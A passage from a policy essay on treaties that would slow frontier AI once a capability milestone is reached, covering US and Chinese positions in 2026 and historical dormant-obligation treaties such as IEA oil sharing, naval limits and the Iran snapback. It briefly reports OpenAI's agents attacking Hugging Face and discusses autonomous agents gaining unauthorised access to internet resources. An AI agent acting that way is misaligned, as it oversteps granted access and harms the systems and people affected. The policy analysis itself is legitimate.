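The sceptic, who thinks false alarms are the main risk, prefers the open option. The worried party does much better with the trigger, and would be content with the open option only if it expected governments to use that option in about three-quarters of the cases in which they should. This may explain why so many people can support preparation and why the most worried of them find it inadequate.

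### Whether an early trigger would be wrong

Defenders of the open option can point to how quickly measures of AI become outdated. Anthropic reports that models' scores on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, rose from the low single digits to near-perfect in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, rose from about 20 per cent to near-perfect in fifteen months. A treaty that relied on either test would soon have needed a different test.

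A trigger based on actual work could also have gone wrong. In early 2025 Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and negotiators might reasonably have set the milestone at half. By May 2026 the share was above 80 per cent, so the slowdown would already have begun, although people still chose the research goals and Anthropic said that Claude could not yet build its own successor. It is debatable whether this would have been a false alarm, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later and some people would now be glad of a slowdown that had started in time to prevent the attack.

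The right threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself. IFP argues that the United States would not have needed to restrict Claude Mythos if important computer systems had been highly secure and defenders had been able to fix new weaknesses quickly. Stronger defences would raise the level of AI capability at which pacing becomes necessary. A treaty with a fixed threshold could therefore impose a slowdown that better security had made unnecessary, or take effect too late if defences had deteriorated.

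These are good reasons to let the parties revise a trigger, but they don't justify leaving it blank indefinitely. States could agree now on a date for choosing the threshold and start testing verification immediately. The date would have to be soon, because AI could advance a lot in a year. States could also agree on a provisional threshold that would apply if they missed the date, so that no state could stall to avoid having one. IFP itself thinks concrete thresholds might help people with different forecasts to compromise.

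## The case against an international brake

Some people think a state should refuse any slowdown of frontier AI, even one that starts only at a distant milestone. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted any slowdown. Their reasons differ, mainly because the United States is ahead and China is trying to catch up.

### Reasons to refuse even a conditional slowdown

A lead in AI improves a country's security because the country with the best models can find and fix weaknesses in its own computer systems before a rival has the tools to exploit them. Goldstein (2026) writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Claude Mythos could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. A country that slows down gives its rival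 time to build similar tools. On 20 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

A rival may also cheat, in which case the state that slowed down loses part of its lead and the danger arrives anyway. A government that signs years in advance commits before it knows how well inspections will work or how large its lead will be. If it waits, it can judge both at the time.

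AI also has large benefits. Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the technology was "almost completely good", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). A triggered slowdown would leave existing AI in use but delay whatever comes next. If automated research does accelerate, new medicines could also arrive faster, so the harm from slowing down would grow along with the danger.

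Finally, the milestone may not bring the feared acceleration. In the earlier worked example, a slowdown causes a loss of 20 and averts a loss of 50 if the milestone is reached. Suppose instead that reaching the milestone brings the loss of 50 only with probability *a*. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if 50*a* is greater than 20, so *a* must be above 40 per cent. If forgone benefits of AI raise the loss from a slowdown to 35, *a* must be above 70 per cent. A combined rule that also requires evidence of acceleration would answer much of this objection, but it would not address cheating or the value of a lead.

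### Washington's position

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that American policy in June 2025 rested on the belief that China was a bad actor that used its authoritarian power to steal American technology, so the United States had to reach superhuman AI first. Axios thought this explained why the federal government had so little interest in regulating AI.

Trump repeatedly rejected a slowdown in September 2026. On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei's essay called for one, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). By contrast, Sam Altman had just written that no amount of competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness, and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

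On 26 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said it was ahead of China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years. He also objected to sharing information, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

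Trump's tone changed after the November midterm elections. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails" in an interview broadcast on 8 November, as long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

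These remarks are consistent if Trump wants the two governments to agree on safeguards against particular dangers, without limiting the pace of development or involving an international regulator. But he has not explained them that way. In early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, still described him as believing that nobody could hold back AI development.

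Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The new Congress could therefore favour more safety regulation at home. But the roundup also describes a push by both parties for tighter controls on chip exports, which could make China less willing to join a slowdown.

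### Beijing's position

China's government has criticised the calls to slow AI without clearly rejecting a slowdown. Asked about them on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, the question also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American national security. Guo may have been objecting to that claim as much as to the idea of slowing down.

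He was more conciliatory the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he called for countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control. He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for this work, and said no country or company could find effective solutions alone. Xi nevertheless raised the subject directly with Trump in Shenzhen, saying the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

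The state-backed Global Times was much harsher, accusing Amodei of trying to curb China's development and exclude it from AI governance, in an editorial quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. This suspicion has some basis. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes that Amodei wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten export controls as well as slow down. On 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump, the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to advanced chips. If China slowed down under those conditions, it would give up its chance to catch up while the United States limited its computing power.

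China does have guardrails on AI, although Trump has defended the American position by saying it has none. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, said in Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026) that China had a fairly complete regulatory system, including specific rules for humanlike AI and AI agents, and denied that the competition was zero-sum. But rules on how companies design and sell AI products don't necessarily slow frontier research. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reported that senior figures in China's AI industry had generally not called for a slowdown. An opponent of a brake can therefore accept that China regulates AI and still doubt that it would agree to develop AI more slowly.

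Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the common assumption that China would carry on if the United States slowed down. He calls it one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries (Lindsay, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, CFR podcast). The American government has not tested the assumption by offering a matched slowdown, so the evidence for either view is weak.

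### Obstacles to AI arms control

Goldstein's article responds to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. He takes four obstacles from that report and adds China, which it never mentions:

1. Arms-control regimes for other technologies took decades to build, and AI may not allow that much time.
2. Past arms control is a poor model, because developers can hide training runs easily and use general-purpose equipment.
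3. Verification has to cover every serious developer in the world, including any that might use the slowdown to get ahead in secret.
4. A pause needs the cooperation of the companies that design and make chips. Total AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300 per cent a year since 2022.
5. China is unlikely to take part. Goldstein thinks it has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage.

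The first four objections are reasons to expect a brake to be difficult, but they don't show that a state should refuse one. The lack of time is also an argument for starting soon. The fourth objection may be less of a problem than it looks, since Goldstein himself notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates chip manufacturing. However, monitoring its factories would not account for chips already sold.

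The fifth objection is the most serious because technical work would not remove it. Goldstein is probably right that a global pause cannot happen without China. Still, the Chinese government could both want to weaken the American lead and fear losing control of AI, in which case it might accept a fair agreement. Goldstein himself thinks a collective effort may be imperative even though the odds are poor.

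Chris McGuire, a CFR fellow and former National Security Council official, is pessimistic about how much the United States and China can agree on. He thinks the limited results of the September summit, which included the incident channel, might already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives China little reason to accept its current position and the United States little reason to share what keeps it ahead.

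The Shenzhen meeting went somewhat further than the September summit. Bessent said that Trump and Xi, besides promising joint guardrails, had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. McGuire's estimate still looks about right, because neither leader has agreed to anything that would slow his own developers.

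### What a lead does to the cost of a promise

People who favour pacing often argue that the leader can slow down without falling behind. That depends on the kind of limit and on whether the rival observes it. Suppose capabilities double every four months in both states, and State B does not use State A's discoveries. The table compares an eight-month lead with the lead of a year and a half that Trump suggested.

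| Arrangement | Eight-month lead | Eighteen-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| A stops, B carries on | B draws level after 8 months | B draws level after 18 months |
| A halves its pace, B carries on | B draws level after 16 months | B draws level after 36 months |
| Both halve their pace | The lead grows to 16 months | The lead grows to 36 months |
| Both stop at the same level of capability | B draws level 8 months after A stops | B draws level 18 months after A stops |

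If A and B both halve their pace, B stays two doublings behind, but each doubling now takes eight months, so A's lead grows from eight months to sixteen. This is the best arrangement for A, and it would confirm B's fear that a slowdown is a way to keep it behind. A common ceiling would shrink the lead, because B could keep advancing until it reached the level at which A had to stop. Trump would presumably reject a ceiling, but a matched reduction in pace would meet his condition that the United States must not fall to second place.

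A longer lead also gives A more protection against cheating. Suppose A halves its pace and takes six months to discover that B has not. An eight-month lead would fall to five months, or to two if A had stopped completely. With an eighteen-month lead, A would still be at least a year ahead. If Trump's estimate is right, the United States could slow down much more safely than he implies, but his caution is more reasonable if the outside estimates of six to eight months are closer.

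A leader could also slow down without an agreement. With an eight-month lead, A can stop or slow down, delaying its progress by up to eight months, before B catches up. If its researchers need only three extra months for safety work, a treaty may not be worth the effort. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, which is longer than the outside estimates of the American lead. A would need B's cooperation to delay that long without falling behind.

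These calculations leave out Trump's objection to opening up American AI. Inspectors verifying a slowdown might learn how the leader trains its models, and the leader has more secrets to lose. Methods that reveal only how operators use their chips would reduce this risk, but until those methods work reliably, the risk is a good reason for the leader to refuse intrusive inspections.

### What opponents might accept

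A government that refuses to slow down might still agree to notify its rival of dangerous incidents. Experts interviewed by VOA thought this was a realistic aim for the US–China channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggested that notification could start when an autonomous AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need to make major AI companies report such incidents to them. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports.

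Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. None of this would require either country to give up a lead. A state would want an early warning even if it thought the intelligence explosion was a fantasy, because mistaking an accident for an attack could start a war.

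Governments would find it harder to agree to report research milestones than to report AI incidents. A country often already knows that one of its hospitals has been hacked, so another government reveals relatively little by admitting that its AI was responsible. But if a government reported that AI now leads half of a company's research, a rival would learn how far ahead the company is and might race harder. However, Anthropic already publishes this share for its own research, so the American government could start by sending China that figure without disclosing anything new.

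## How earlier treaties with dormant obligations fared

Governments have accepted dormant obligations before, in agreements on oil, battleships, sanctions, refugees, mining on the Moon and nuclear accidents. These cases give some idea of what States A and B might do when their commission finds that the milestone has been reached. They give little support to the idea that a well-drafted trigger is enough. The most carefully designed trigger, in a 1974 oil treaty, has apparently never been used, although the agency responsible for it has responded to six oil crises by other means.

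### Oil sharing at a 7 per cent shortfall

During the oil embargo of 1973–74, the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) could act together only by unanimous decision, so any one of them could block a response. In 1974, the sixteen governments named in the preamble of Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* agreed to share oil in the next emergency without another political decision. The treaty also created the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run the system.

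The duties begin when the group "sustains or can reasonably be expected to sustain" a 7 per cent cut in its daily oil supply. Members must then reduce consumption and share the remaining oil, and at 12 per cent they must reduce consumption further. A separate trigger applies when a single member loses oil supplies equal to more than 7 per cent of its normal consumption. That member absorbs the first 7 per cent and the others make up the rest. A country that normally uses a million barrels a day and loses 100,000 would therefore bear 70,000 and receive 30,000.

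The IEA's secretariat decides whether the threshold has been reached. According to the IEA's official history, the founders wanted impartial civil servants to make this finding because governments might let politics influence it. The duties then take effect within 24 days unless about three-quarters of the member governments, holding at least 60 per cent of the votes, vote to stop them. Neither the United States nor the European Union countries could block the finding alone, whereas either A or B could block a finding in the invented AI agreement.

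The 7 per cent figure was less objective than it looks, because the secretariat could calculate normal supplies from past statistics but often had to estimate the loss from industry forecasts and diplomatic reports. Oil is also much easier to measure than AI's share of research.

In May 1979, after the Iranian revolution had disrupted oil exports, Sweden's shortfall exceeded 7 per cent and it asked the IEA to activate the single-country trigger of its oil-sharing system. The governing board found too little support for the request and sent it back to the secretariat for more study. The secretariat attributed the shortage to a severe winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, price controls and technical problems. Some oil companies offered to consider helping, and the shortage eased without anyone having to share oil.

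A year later the agency's director said the system would cover shortages caused by wars, embargoes and major natural disasters, but not strikes, normal market movements or shortages that would soon end. The list was reasonable, but it gave the secretariat more room to decline a request after the threshold had been reached. An AI commission could likewise decline to act by deciding that a rise in automation was temporary or the result of an unusual project.

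The group as a whole never lost 7 per cent in that crisis, yet oil prices doubled during 1979 and approached $40 a barrel by the end of 1980. The threshold was too high for the agreement to prevent serious economic damage. Members had agreed to cut their demand by about 5 per cent, but the IEA history says this promise was substantially weakened because it was not legally binding and set no share for each country. They also took other measures, partly to avoid conditions that would justify the single-country trigger, which they regarded as "relatively heavy and costly".

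In 1981 and 1984 the members of the International Energy Agency adopted a more flexible system that could respond to smaller oil shortages. When a significant disruption occurs, the agency's governing board must meet promptly, and governments then agree on how much oil to release from their reserves and what other measures to take. In adopting this system, the members gave up automatic activation, which had been the main purpose of the 1974 design.

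The new system could also be slow. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Oil & Gas Journal's editorial *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* complained that the agency had again failed to recommend a release and would not say when it might. It also called the 7 per cent trigger arbitrary and too loosely measured. The members first released stocks together in 1991, then again in 2005, in 2011 and twice in 2022, according to The Whistler's *IEA To Release 400 Million Barrels Of Oil Amid Middle East Crisis*.

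### The Hormuz disruption of 2026

War broke out in the Middle East on 28 February 2026, and oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz fell to less than a tenth of their previous level. Eastern Eye's *IEA orders record oil reserve release as Hormuz disruption rattles global markets* reported that the IEA estimated the loss at about 15 million barrels of crude a day. The strait had carried about 20 million barrels a day, roughly a fifth of the world's oil, so the loss was around 15 per cent of world supply.

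When the secretariat lacks detailed data, its 1994 manual lets it assume that members lose oil in proportion to the world as a whole. By that rough estimate, the shortfall was about twice the 7 per cent threshold. But the members again chose to release stocks instead of activating oil sharing. On 11 March, 11 days into the war, all 32 agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than double the previous record. KIOS's *Countries agree to a historic release of stockpiled oil to ease global disruption* (2026) noted that the price of oil had briefly risen from about $70 to nearly $120 a barrel and was just under $90 after the announcement.

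Each country chose its own pace. Japan promised about 80 million barrels, Germany 19.5 million and Britain 13.5 million. By mid-October members had released about 330 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That is about 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months, a tenth of the loss estimated in March. Some members had released more than they promised, and the expected total had risen to about 430 million barrels.

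The members did agree to speed up. On 7 October they gave priority to diesel, and they still held about 1.1 billion barrels (Fitzgerald, 2026, *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks*). The following week they promised to release the remaining 100 million or so barrels quickly, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel (Schuler, 2026, *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*).

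All of this depended on a duty that applied from the start. Members had to hold reserves equal to 60 days of net imports, which the board later raised to 90. Some members fell short at times, but the group's stocks rose from 109 days in 1975 to 193 in 1986. The sharing rules went unused for half a century, while the stockpiles became the agency's main tool. For AI, the equivalents would be inspectors and a tested way to stop a training run, which could be useful even if the parties never agreed that the milestone had been reached.

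### Battleships and the rival outside the treaty

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 tied its limits to what rivals did. Its triggers loosened limits, while those for an AI slowdown would impose them. The United States, Britain and France signed, but Japan did not. The text, which NavWeaps published as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. If any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept the gun limit by 1 April 1937, that limit would rise to 16 inches.

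Japan had been a party to the 1922 treaty, so it could raise the limit by refusing to accept it. In January 1937 Japan said it opposed limiting the type of weapon without limiting numbers, according to a telegram by the US secretary of state, Hull (1937), in *500.A15A5/855*. It formally refused on 27 March, as the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 April 1937 vol 322 cc169-70* (1937). The limit rose five days later without a vote or any dispute about the facts.

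Later that year, the United States tried once more to save the lower limit. In telegram *500.A15A5/883a*, the State Department told American ambassadors to ask the other naval powers whether they would still keep to 14 inches, because the president soon had to choose guns for two new ships. The attempt failed, and the Americans fitted 16-inch guns.

Britain could not make the same change. It had to order the guns for its 1937 ships by late 1936, before Japan had answered, according to the historian Matthew Wright on the website Navy General Board. The five ships of the King George V class therefore all carried 14-inch guns. A date that seems fair can favour the state with the shorter production schedule. AI developers also commit computing power and staff to projects months ahead, so a trigger could take effect when one developer is starting a training run and another has just finished one.

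Article 25 let parties exceed the limit on tonnage, but not automatically. If a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, any party could give notice that its security required it to exceed them too. The parties would then consult, and after three months each could depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

The parties needed to know what Japan was building to use this clause, but they did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament in June 1937 that Japan no longer exchanged naval information with Britain (Hansard, *HC Deb 02 June 1937 vol 324 cc997-8*). In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its plans, citing "persistent and cumulative reports" of larger ships, according to a chronology on ibiblio. Japan declined to give information or assurances, or to discuss future limits (Hansard, *HC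 Deb 14 February 1938 vol 331 c1515*).

The American government decided to go ahead. In *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, a telegram of 8 March, Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that the condition had been met, but argued that Japan's refusal to answer itself affected American security. He was right about the ships. The previous November, Japan had begun building the Yamato, which would displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns. Japanese naval circles nevertheless claimed in April that larger American ships would compel Japan to build bigger ones too, according to the Domei news agency, quoted in Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*.

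On 30 June 1938, as the three months ran out, the three signatories agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Britain had wanted a lower figure, partly because its home dockyards could not take the wider ships that such a displacement would probably require. It announced that it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). Italy accepted the new limit that December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). When war began in September 1939, Britain invoked another clause to suspend its obligations, according to a State Department letter (1939).

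An AI agreement could avoid Hull's difficulty by making secrecy itself a trigger. If a state refused to report its automation figures or admit inspectors for, say, 60 days, the others could respond without proving what it was hiding. They would still need to decide on the right response. In the naval case, a rival's secrecy freed the other states to build more, and an AI treaty with the same rule could restart the race it was meant to slow.

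### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 contained a snapback, a clause that restores suspended measures automatically unless a body votes to keep them suspended. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another. The earlier UN sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the relief in place.

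A permanent member can normally use its veto to block sanctions, but here it could use its veto to end Iran's sanctions relief. Russia and China could not protect Iran by voting no, and the state giving notice did not have to persuade anyone else on the Council.

The United States tried to use the clause on 20 August 2020, although it had withdrawn from the nuclear deal two years earlier. It argued that it could still give notice because the resolution named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, declined to take the matter further. In September the United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but nearly every other government ignored the announcement. The next US administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

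Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. They had a much better claim because they had remained in the deal and Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent since 2021, despite an agreed limit of 3.67 per cent. They offered to postpone the snapback if Iran restored inspections and returned to talks with the United States. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed on 19 September with four votes in favour, and a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the snapback by six months failed a week later, also with four. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and the European Union restored its own.

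Iran, Russia and China argued that the notice was invalid because the three European governments had broken their own commitments and had not completed the deal's dispute procedure. In October they declared that Resolution 2231 and its restrictions had expired. The snapback formally restored the sanctions, but Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, refused to recognise them.

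The expiry date probably influenced the timing. The Europeans had tolerated Iran's 60 per cent enrichment for four years and gave notice just over seven weeks before they would have lost the option. An AI agreement with dormant obligations and a fixed term might produce a similar rush to activate them before the term ends. The 2020 dispute also shows that drafters have to be precise about who can activate the obligations as well as what justifies doing so. A state that had given notice of withdrawal from an AI treaty might still want to activate the treaty's obligations against a rival.

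### Temporary protection in the European Union

The EU's Temporary Protection Directive also contains dormant duties, although it is a law among member states rather than a treaty between rivals. The EU adopted it in 2001, after the wars in the former Yugoslavia, to deal with a "mass influx" of displaced people. Once it is triggered, member states must give those people residence permits, the right to work, and access to housing, schools and medical care, without examining each case first.

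The directive describes a mass influx as the arrival of a large number of displaced people from a particular country or area, but sets no minimum number. The European Commission must propose activation, and member governments then decide by a qualified majority. Under current rules, that usually means at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

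Nobody activated the EU's Temporary Protection Directive for more than 20 years. Italy and Malta tried to use it in 2011, when people were fleeing unrest in North Africa. In 2015 more than a million people reached Europe by sea, many of them from Syria. That would seem to be a "mass influx", the directive's trigger, in any ordinary sense of the term, but the European Commission did not propose activation, and governments were bitterly divided over how to share responsibility for refugees. In 2020 the Commission proposed repealing and replacing the directive.

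Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 2 March, the European Commission proposed activating the EU's Temporary Protection Directive, and the member governments unanimously approved the proposal on 4 March. More than four million people eventually received protection, which governments repeatedly extended.

The directive's wording had not changed since 2015, so it cannot explain why governments responded differently. Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa, many governments saw helping them as part of opposing Russia, and the countries receiving most of them at first, such as Poland, wanted the directive activated. Because the trigger was vague, governments could leave the directive unused until they agreed, then activate it within eight days. An AI milestone that two governments had to declare by consensus would probably work similarly.

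### Mining the Moon when it becomes feasible

The 1979 Moon Agreement more closely resembles an agreement triggered by AI milestones, because its dormant obligation depends on technological progress. Article 11(5) commits the parties to establish an international regime for mining the Moon when that "is about to become feasible". The regime's aims would include sharing the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries.

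The 1979 Moon Agreement requires its parties to set up a regime to govern mining when mining is "about to become feasible", but it does not define "feasible" or specify how much warning "about to" requires. A robot that collects a few kilograms of rock for scientists could be enough to show that mining is feasible, or investors might insist on a profitable mine. Under Article 18, a third of the parties can, if a majority agree, request a review conference, which would consider the mining regime in light of new technology. The UN General Assembly discussed a review in 1994 but took no further action, and the parties have never found that mining is about to become feasible.

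Such a finding would have limited effect because most spacefaring nations are not bound by the agreement. It entered into force in 1984 after only five ratifications. The United States, Russia and China never joined, while India and France signed but did not ratify. The number of parties reached 18, then fell to 17 when Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024.

The sceptic in the earlier worked example signs because it expects the milestone to be remote. Commercial mining on the Moon was extremely remote in 1979, but the leading space powers still did not join the Moon Agreement. In the United States, supporters of space settlement campaigned against it because they feared that a duty to share the benefits would drive investors away. The agreement also declared the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind", a principle that applied immediately. A government could therefore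 object to that principle as well as to the future regime, whose terms nobody had written.

As mining became more plausible, the United States and its partners made other arrangements. A 2015 US law gave American citizens rights to the space resources they extract. The Artemis Accords of 2020 state that extracting resources does not in itself amount to claiming territory. The Accords are non-binding, and more than 50 countries have signed them. The states with the best prospects of mining had little reason to return to an agreement that might limit them.

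For AI agreements, the content of the duties matters as much as the trigger. Article 11(5) starts a negotiation instead of bringing a known set of rules into force, and MacAskill's intelligence explosion convention would do the same. If A and B agreed only to negotiate a slowdown when AI was about to take over most research, A would enter those talks with a valuable lead and good reason to delay them.

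### Telling other states about nuclear accidents

States have more readily accepted duties to share information. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if these could create such a risk, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches.

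Each government decided for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report. No notice under the rule on accidental detonation is well known, which is partly good news, since the rule covers only extremely serious events. The closest public example may be the October 1986 accident near Bermuda aboard K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan about the accident before the submarine sank and assured him there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. He might well have done this without the agreement, but both governments were already used to sending such messages.

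The duty to announce missile launches was more routine, and in 1988 the two countries extended it to all launches of their intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Regular notices give officials practice using the channel before an emergency. A US–China AI channel that carried only reports of disasters might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986 in response to Chernobyl, five months after the accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. The convention requires a state to notify others "forthwith" if an accident has released, or may release, radioactive material that crosses a border and could affect another country's radiological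 safety.

The state where the accident happens usually has to make that judgement. Japan reported the Fukushima accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency in March 2011. But the next month, the plant's operator discharged more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japan replied that it had not broken international law.

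In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that does not occur naturally, but no government notified the others of an accident. A large group of scientists later traced the material to the southern Urals and named the Mayak nuclear plant as the likely source. Russia denied this. The amounts measured in Europe were too small to threaten health, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify.

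Radiation crosses borders, so outsiders had at least some evidence in these cases. Automated research inside a company leaves no such trace, so notices of research milestones would need checks that the nuclear convention could work without.

### Which triggers states used

| Agreement | Trigger | Who decided | What states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil treaty, 1974 | A 7% loss of oil supply | IEA secretariat, unless members blocked it | Turned down Sweden's request in 1979; used looser stock releases in later crises |
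| Naval treaty, 14-inch guns | A Washington treaty party refuses by 1 April 1937 | Nobody; the date settled it | The limit rose to 16 inches |
| Naval treaty, 35,000 tons | An outside state exceeds the limits | Any party, by notice | Negotiated a limit of 45,000 tons in 1938 |
| Iran snapback, 2015 | Significant non-performance | Any participant in the deal, by notice | Rejected the US attempt in 2020; sanctions returned in 2025, with their validity disputed |
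| Temporary protection, 2001 | A mass influx | EU governments, by majority | Did not use it until 2022, then acted in eight days |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Mining about to become feasible | Not specified; a review conference may consider it | Major space powers stayed out; no mining regime |
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | A nuclear incident that risks war | The state involved | No well-known notice of an accidental detonation risk |
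| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A significant release across borders | Usually the state involved | Mixed reporting |

States did not use a trigger just because it was precisely defined. The oil treaty had the clearest numerical threshold and a procedure that was hard to block, but its members found other solutions. The EU acted on a phrase that contained no number. Precision probably did prevent an argument over 14-inch guns, because the parties only had to check the date and Japan's reply.

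The wishes of whoever could activate the trigger seem to have mattered much more. The naval powers used their clauses to free themselves from limits. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback to pressure Iran. EU governments activated temporary protection once they wanted to admit the people it covered. Oil sharing, by contrast, would have taken oil from most of the governments involved, and it was never used. A coordinated slowdown is closer to oil sharing, since both A and B would have to give up something valuable when the trigger fired.

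It also helped if one state could start the process alone, as with the snapback and the tonnage rule. Temporary protection, by contrast, needed a proposal and a majority. But a right to start a slowdown by notice would be dangerous between unequal rivals. State B, eight months behind State A, might want to give notice as soon as it plausibly could, just to make A stop. A safer rule would let either state start the joint evaluation alone but require a finding by neutral experts before the slowdown. The other state could then no longer keep the whole process dormant, although it could still reject the experts' finding.

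States may use a milder alternative instead of the duty that the drafters cared about most. IEA members preferred stock releases to oil sharing, and in 2026 they released a great deal of oil. States A and B might likewise respond to a milestone with more reporting and joint tests, and never slow down. That would be a good result if the tests found little danger. But if AI progress were accelerating rapidly, the two governments could easily use these measures to appear to act while they kept racing.

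### What so few cases can show

The table contains only eight triggers, and several have had just one or two real tests. The triggers also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of their drafting. The EU's 2022 decision, for instance, followed a major invasion nearby, and the governments that wanted to act were no longer the same ones as before. One clear success for a numerical trigger would change the comparison considerably.

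The selection of treaties is also skewed, because famous treaties tend to involve crises, while a dormant duty that discouraged bad behaviour may leave no record. The IEA history suggests that consuming countries' readiness to share oil may have deterred producers from cutting supplies more often, though nobody can verify this.

Most importantly, none of these agreements required two leading rivals to restrain themselves when the trigger was met. The naval clauses released their parties from restraint, the snapback put the burden on Iran, and the oil and refugee systems joined states that were mostly friendly. The accidents agreement joined two rivals, but it mainly required them to share information. These cases can suggest how a coordinated slowdown might fail, but they include no example of rivals honouring or refusing one.

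## Whether uncertainty about the danger point helps or hurts agreement

No historical case tests whether two leading rivals would restrain themselves when a trigger fires, so the evidence comes from theory and laboratory games. Some of it suggests that states agree more easily when they don't know who will gain from the rules. Other work suggests that cooperation collapses when nobody knows where the danger lies. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. The United States and China know a fair amount about who is ahead in AI and very little about how far AI can advance before it becomes dangerous, and both conditions make agreement harder.

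### The veil of uncertainty

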